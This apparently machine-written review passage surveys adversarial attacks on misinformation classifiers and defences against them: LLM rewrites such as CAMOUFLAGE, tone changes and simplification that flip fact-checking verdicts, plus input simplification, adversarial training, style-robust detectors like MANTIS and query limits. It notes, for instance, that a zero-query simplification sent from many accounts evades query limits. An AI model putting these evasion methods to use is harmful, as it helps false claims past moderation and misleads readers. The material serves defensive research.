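The simplifier changed the classifier's verdict on 125 of the 1,000 texts, a raw success rate of 12.5%. Multiplying that by the 90% of all texts that kept their meaning gives about 11%, but only 45 texts, or 4.5%, both changed the verdict and kept their meaning. The estimate is too high because only 36% of the texts that changed the verdict kept their meaning. This is why InCrediblAE's organisers sampled successful attacks instead of all altered texts, and a test of MUSS would have to do the same.

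An attack that tries many versions of a text and stops when the classifier's verdict changes is likely to stop at a version that changed the meaning, since those versions change verdicts most easily. A single simplification isn't selected this way, so a zero-query test might have a lower raw success rate than BeamAttack and still produce more texts that repeat the original falsehood.

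## Defences, including simplification itself

A platform can also simplify every incoming text before classifying it, which may turn a claim that an attacker has obscured with complicated language back into plain words. Bethany and colleagues tried this against their own attack, CAMOUFLAGE, in which GPT-4o rewrites a claim until a fact-checking system changes its verdict.

### Simplifying the input

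The defence also uses GPT-4o, this time with instructions to keep the exact meaning, use simple and direct language, and remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers. Bethany and colleagues applied it to the rewrites that had fooled each of the four systems.

| System | Attack success rate | After simplifying the input | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65% |
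| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 48% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 40% |

For Perplexity, this means about 45 successful attacks instead of 86.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. The test included only rewrites that had changed a verdict, so almost any further rewording had a chance of changing it back. Without a control that rewords the text but doesn't simplify it, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from plain language. The test therefore also left out failed attacks, some of which might have succeeded after simplification.

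Removing a qualifier such as "reportedly" helps the fact-checker if an attacker added it to a false claim, because this restores the original. But if an honest writer used the word, deleting it turns a careful statement into an unsupported one.

Bethany and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on ordinary claims with the defence on. A platform would need to know this because most of its posts are not attacks. Suppose it receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are false, and the defence catches 10 false posts that would otherwise have got through. If simplification also makes the classifier wrongly reject an additional 1% of the 9,900 true posts, it creates 99 new false alarms, or about ten for every extra false post caught. GPT-4o may well cause fewer errors than that, but the older simplifiers that Van and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on ordinary text in every case.

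They also added the defence after the attack had finished. A real attacker would query the defended system from the start. CAMOUFLAGE could do this without changes, because it uses only the final verdict, and it would keep the rewrites that still worked after simplification. Such an attacker's success rate could be much higher than the table suggests.

### Why the same operation can attack and defend

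Whether simplification helps or harms a classifier depends on how readable the text already is and what wording the classifier handles well. CAMOUFLAGE had lowered the claims' average reading ease from 64 to around 40, and simplifying them as a defence brought it back up to between 53 and 56. The same simplifier would push an unaltered claim above 64, possibly into wording that the classifier handles less well.

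This explanation fits the results but is incomplete. ClaimBuster's rewrites recovered the largest share of their lost readability, yet the defence helped ClaimBuster least. Familiar wording can also mislead a classifier that associates it with the wrong label.

The clearest example of this involves changes in tone. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing the facts. They gave the articles to Llama 3.1 8B, with no special training for the task, and recorded whether each changed verdict went from fake to real or from real to fake. The table shows how many of the fake articles were labelled fake before the rewrite but real after it.

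| New tone | PolitiFact (politics) | GossipCop (celebrity news) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4 of 22 | 26 of 267 |
| Negative | 2 of 22 | 34 of 267 |
| Neutral | 10 of 22 | 128 of 267 |

The classifier missed nearly half of these articles after one neutral rewrite, made without querying it. Llama was already a weak detector, and the test sets contained 45 and 792 fake articles, but the difference between the tones is large. A simplifier that replaces lurid words with plain ones may have a similar effect.

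Tahmasebi and colleagues then used neutral rewriting as the defence. Their detector, AdSent, is a version of Llama fine-tuned on neutral rewrites of the training articles, and it also neutralises each new article before classifying it. The training is essential, as the results on the same neutral GossipCop articles show:

| Detector | Real articles labelled real | Fake articles labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
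| Qwen 2.5 7B, no special training | 99% | 4% |
| SheepDog, trained on other style changes | 7% | 96% |
| AdSent | 89% | 72% |

The same rewrite made Qwen accept nearly everything and SheepDog reject nearly everything. A platform that put a neutraliser or simplifier in front of its existing classifier could get either result, so it would have to retrain the classifier on rewritten text first.

AdSent has the advantage that an article's starting tone hardly matters. When Tahmasebi and colleagues made articles positive or negative and then neutralised them, Llama's scores stayed within two points of its scores on articles neutralised directly. There is little evidence that neutral rewriting preserves facts, though. One expert compared ten neutral rewrites with their originals and found no factual changes, but a rewriter that altered facts in a quarter of articles would still have about a 6%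 chance of passing that check.

Neither kind of preprocessing can restore information that the attacker has removed. If the attack is itself a simplification, a second simplifier will probably change the text little, so the classifier will receive roughly what the attacker submitted. The CAMOUFLAGE result therefore gives little reason to expect that simplifying inputs would stop a simplification attack.

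### Training on simplified text

A defender can add simplified texts to the training data instead of rewriting every input. This trains the classifier to give a text and its simplified version the same label. Van and colleagues did this for the task of finding relations between named entities. They simplified the training sentences and added the versions that still contained both names to the original data.

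On ordinary test sentences, F1 rose by 1.82 to 1.98 points for the LSTM and by 0.7 to 1.3 for SpanBERT, depending on the simplifier. This shows that the extra data was useful, but it isn't a test of robustness. The scores on simplified test sentences are closer to one:

| Classifier and simplifier | Trained on originals | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ACCESS | 59.95 | 62.64 |
| LSTM, NTS | 60.47 | 62.91 |
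| SpanBERT, ACCESS | 62.42 | 65.14 |
| SpanBERT, NTS | 62.20 | 65.32 |

The gains here are larger, between 2.4 and 3.1 points. For SpanBERT with ACCESS, training reduced the gap between ordinary and simplified sentences by about a third, from 4.3 points to 2.9.

Training on simplified text improved SpanBERT, but it still did better on the original text. It scored 68.00 on the original sentences and 66.43 when Van and colleagues simplified every sentence they could without losing either name.

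On MNLI, the sentence-pair task, adding simplified pairs to the training data raised accuracy on ordinary pairs by about half a point but barely raised it on pairs simplified by ACCESS, from 71.10% to 71.21%. The amount added was much smaller here, an extra 5% of the training data. But no amount of training can help a classifier recover a "not" that the simplifier has deleted, and this kind of failure is more worrying for a misinformation classifier.

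This experiment did not test misinformation. A defender who tried it on false claims would need to check the simplified training texts for lost details. For example, if simplification dropped "all" from the refuted claim "The city closed all public libraries", the classifier would learn to label "The city closed public libraries" as refuted.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds successful attacks to the training data, each with the label of the original text. Przybyła and colleagues used it to prepare the secret classifier for the InCrediblAE competition. They trained RoBERTa on each task, attacked its training texts with BERT-ATTACK, and trained it again on the originals and the successful attacks. For news articles, they attacked only 6,000 of the training texts to save computing time.

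The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each of two attacks changed on an ordinary BERT classifier and on this RoBERTa. BERT-ATTACK replaces words, while the entry from team TurQUaz mainly splits words and inserts look-alike characters.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK: BERT | BERT-ATTACK: RoBERTa | TurQUaz: BERT | TurQUaz: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 70 | 32 | 68 | 26 |
| Fact-checking | 77 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
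| Rumours | 44 | 41 | 38 | 28 |
| Biased news | 96 | 67 | 84 | 47 |
| COVID-19 | 74 | 68 | 96 | 75 |

On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK's success rate fell by more than half, but a stronger search removed most of that protection. TextTrojaners' BeamAttack entry changed 99% of BERT's verdicts and 97% of RoBERTa's, although its average number of queries rose from about 4,100 against BERT to 10,300 against RoBERTa. Adversarial training can therefore make an attack require more queries without preventing it. On fact-checking it didn't even increase the number of queries, as the same attack needed 499 against RoBERTa and 1,391 against BERT.

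The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because RoBERTa and BERT are different models, pretrained on different amounts of general text. In the TurQUaz results, RoBERTa's training against attacks covered only replaced words, yet its advantage over BERT was at least as large against split words and strange characters. RoBERTa may process unusual strings better, or the training may have made it more robust in general. Testing a RoBERTa without this training against the same attacks would have helped to separate these explanations.

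Wrong labels may explain why fact-checking didn't improve. When BERT-ATTACK changes a year in a supported claim, the evidence no longer supports the claim, but the training example keeps the label "supported". Raters found that the competition's word-replacing attacks on this task usually changed the meaning, so RoBERTa may have learned to ignore the details it should have checked.

### Weakening the cue words

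Other defences are meant to stop a classifier from relying on the wording of a claim. This could help against simplification, because if a classifier gives no weight to "only ever", its verdict should not change when those words are removed, unless the meaning changes too.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several methods for classifiers trained on FEVER. One gives less weight to training examples in which a phrase such as "did not" predicts the label. It raised BERT's accuracy by 3.3 points on test pairs in which such phrases occur equally often with both labels. Two related methods, which reduce the influence of examples that are easy to label from the claim alone, gained more than 7.5 points.

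A method called CLEVER trains one model on the claim and evidence together and another on the claim alone, then subtracts the second model's output from the first's:

corrected score = score(claim, evidence) − score(claim alone)

Suppose the full model gives "refuted" a score of 2.5, but the claim-only model gives it 2.0 because the claim contains "did not". Subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0.5, roughly what the evidence contributed. CLEVER beat variants of Product of Experts, one of the two related methods, by at least 5.85 points on the balanced pairs.

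Those pairs test whether a classifier uses the evidence, but not whether its verdict stays the same after a rewrite, and the evidence still has to match the simplified claim. According to the survey, defences exist for only 13 of the 53 attacks on fact-checking systems it lists. Those 13 include one form of lexical substitution, but not the casual rewrites or the replacement of names with general terms, both of which resemble what simplifiers do.

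One defence against deleted evidence is to train models to recognise when a passage no longer settles a claim. In the study that removed dates and adverbs from evidence, this training improved scores by up to 16.83 F1 points. It would let a system answer "not enough info" instead of guessing, though it couldn't restore a missing date.

### Detectors trained to ignore style

Most recent work on style follows SheepDog, a fake-news detector that Jiaying Wu, Jiafeng Guo and Bryan Hooi introduced in 2024. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* describes how GPT-3.5 rewrote each training article in four tones: objective, neutral, sensational and emotionally triggering. The detector learns from these versions to keep the same verdict when the tone changes. Wu, Guo and Hooi tested it on fake stories disguised as the work of reputable newspapers and real stories disguised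 as tabloid articles.

Later researchers argue that this doesn't go far enough. *FactGuard* (2025) objects that generating more styles doesn't fully remove the interference from style, and proposes a detector that concentrates on the events in an article. *MANTIS* (2026) keeps the idea of rewriting but chooses the rewrites differently. GPT-5-mini produces six versions of each English training article, varying its writing style, its emotion and how strongly it seeks attention. At each training step, the detector uses the original and whichever version it currently finds hardest:

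loss = λ × loss(original) + (1 − λ) × largest loss among the six rewrites

The weight λ is between 0.71 and 0.75, so the original counts for more. The rewriting happens before training, and new articles go to the detector without being rewritten. In a test on Chinese news, this method took 0.167 hours of GPU time, compared with 14.034 for AdSent, which rewrites every article it classifies.

The main measure of robustness is the share of correctly classified articles for which at least one of three test rewrites changes the verdict.

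| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 15.04% | 17.79% |
| SheepDog | 16.46% | 8.61% |
| AdSent | 8.64% | 12.87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on originals only | 11.84% | 9.13% |
| The same, with a random rewrite | 9.83% | 8.95% |
| The same, with the hardest rewrite (MANTIS) | 7.51% | 5.06% |

The last three rows use the same base model, so they provide the comparison that InCrediblAE lacks. Training on the hardest rewrites lowered the failure rate by about four points on both datasets. Training on random rewrites hardly helped on GossipCop. This suggests that adding simplifications to the training data indiscriminately might be a weak defence, and that a defender should concentrate on the ones that cause errors.

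The PolitiFact results are less informative because the test set has 90 articles, so the difference between MANTIS and AdSent is about one article. The same is true of some results on SheepDog's disguised articles, where MANTIS was about one point more accurate than AdSent on two of the four sets and less accurate on the other two.

Two annotators found that 58 of 60 sampled rewrites, in English and Chinese, kept the original factual claims. But if 3% of all rewrites are faulty, roughly 10% of articles will have at least one faulty version among three. This is more than the 5.06% failure rate on GossipCop, so in some of the remaining failures the classifier may have responded correctly to a changed claim. To find out, the annotators would have to check the rewrites that changed a verdict.

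None of these detectors was trained or tested on simplified text. The closest match is the tabloid style in *MANTIS*, which uses shorter sentences and a conversational tone. But the tests apparently apply it only to real news and give fake news a mainstream style, so they don't show how well the detectors catch false stories rewritten in short, plain sentences. SheepDog's failure on neutral articles suggests that robustness to one kind of rewriting may not carry over to another.

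### Comparing several rewrites

A defender could also classify several rewrites of each incoming text and send the text to a human moderator if the verdicts disagree. Suppose a false post has fooled the classifier, but each new rewrite independently has a 20% chance of being labelled not credible. With three rewrites, the post would go to a moderator 49% of the time. However, if the classifier wrongly labels 5% of rewrites of true posts not credible, 14% of true posts would also go to a moderator. Real rewrites of one text aren't independent, so both numbers would probably be lower.

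The *MANTIS* results suggest that such a check could be useful, though the paper doesn't test one. Of the GossipCop articles that an untrained Llama 3.1 8B first classified correctly, it misclassified about 309 after at least one of the three rewrites. A majority vote among the three would have been right in the 165 cases where only one rewrite caused the error, and wrong in the other 144 or so. However, the experimenters made these rewrites from the original articles and apparently used the correct labels to choose their direction, and a platform would have neither the originals nor the labels.

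The choice of rewrites would matter more than their number in a defence against simplification. The classifier is likely to give the same verdict on three additional plain versions of a plain text. A formal version might expose a disagreement between verdicts, provided that the language model doesn't invent details to make the text sound formal.

### Limiting queries

InCrediblAE's most successful attacks needed hundreds or thousands of queries per text, so Przybyła and colleagues recommend limiting access to the classifier as the first barrier. They don't test this, but the 50-query results described earlier support it. With that limit, BERT-ATTACK went from changing nearly all of BERT's verdicts on news articles to changing none. Limits hinder the language-model attacks less, because those can succeed within about ten queries.

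No query limit that still allows posting can stop a zero-query rewrite, because the attacker simplifies the text on their own computer and submits it once, as a normal post. If one simplification gets 15% of false posts past the classifier, someone who submits 1,000 false posts, each from a different account, gets about 150 published. Hiding the classifier's scores doesn't help either, since the attacker never looks at them.

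The platform can lower that 15% only by making the classifier's verdict more reliable or by having people review more posts. A limit is still worth having because it stops the attacker from retrying the 850 posts that failed.

### A test for defenders

To find out whether a defence works against simplification, a platform needs labelled claims, both true and false, and several versions of each one. Changing one thing at a time shows what the classifier reacts to:

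| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary accuracy |
| Word substitution only | Dependence on particular words |
| Sentence splitting only | Dependence on sentence structure |
| Deletion only | Response to missing detail |
| Full simplification | The attack as a user would carry it out |
| Paraphrase at the original reading level | The effect of any rewording |

The paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the full simplification does. If both change the same share of verdicts, the classifier is sensitive to rewording in general, and training it on simple language alone would be too narrow a fix.

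People then compare each rewrite with its original, without seeing the classifier's verdicts, and decide whether the meaning and the correct label are unchanged. If they can't check every rewrite, they should at least check those that changed a verdict. Deletions will fail this check most often, but those that fail are worth keeping because they show whether the classifier changes its verdict when it should.

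The platform runs every version through the classifier with and without the defence. The main result is the share of false claims that the classifier rejects in their original form but accepts after a faithful simplification. The platform also needs to measure the share of true claims that the classifier rejects because of the defence, including true claims already written in plain language. Otherwise a defence could score well by making the classifier reject simple writing.

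A test that uses separate texts for simplification and paraphrase needs about 700 false claims in each group to reliably distinguish a 10% success rate from a 15% one. These must all be claims that the classifier initially caught. Using the same claims for both usually reduces the number needed.

Tests of a defence should include an attacker who has full knowledge of how the defended system works and can, for example, generate ten simplifications of each claim and keep any that evade detection. A defence that stops one fixed set of rewrites may fail against an attacker who can try several and choose the ones that work.
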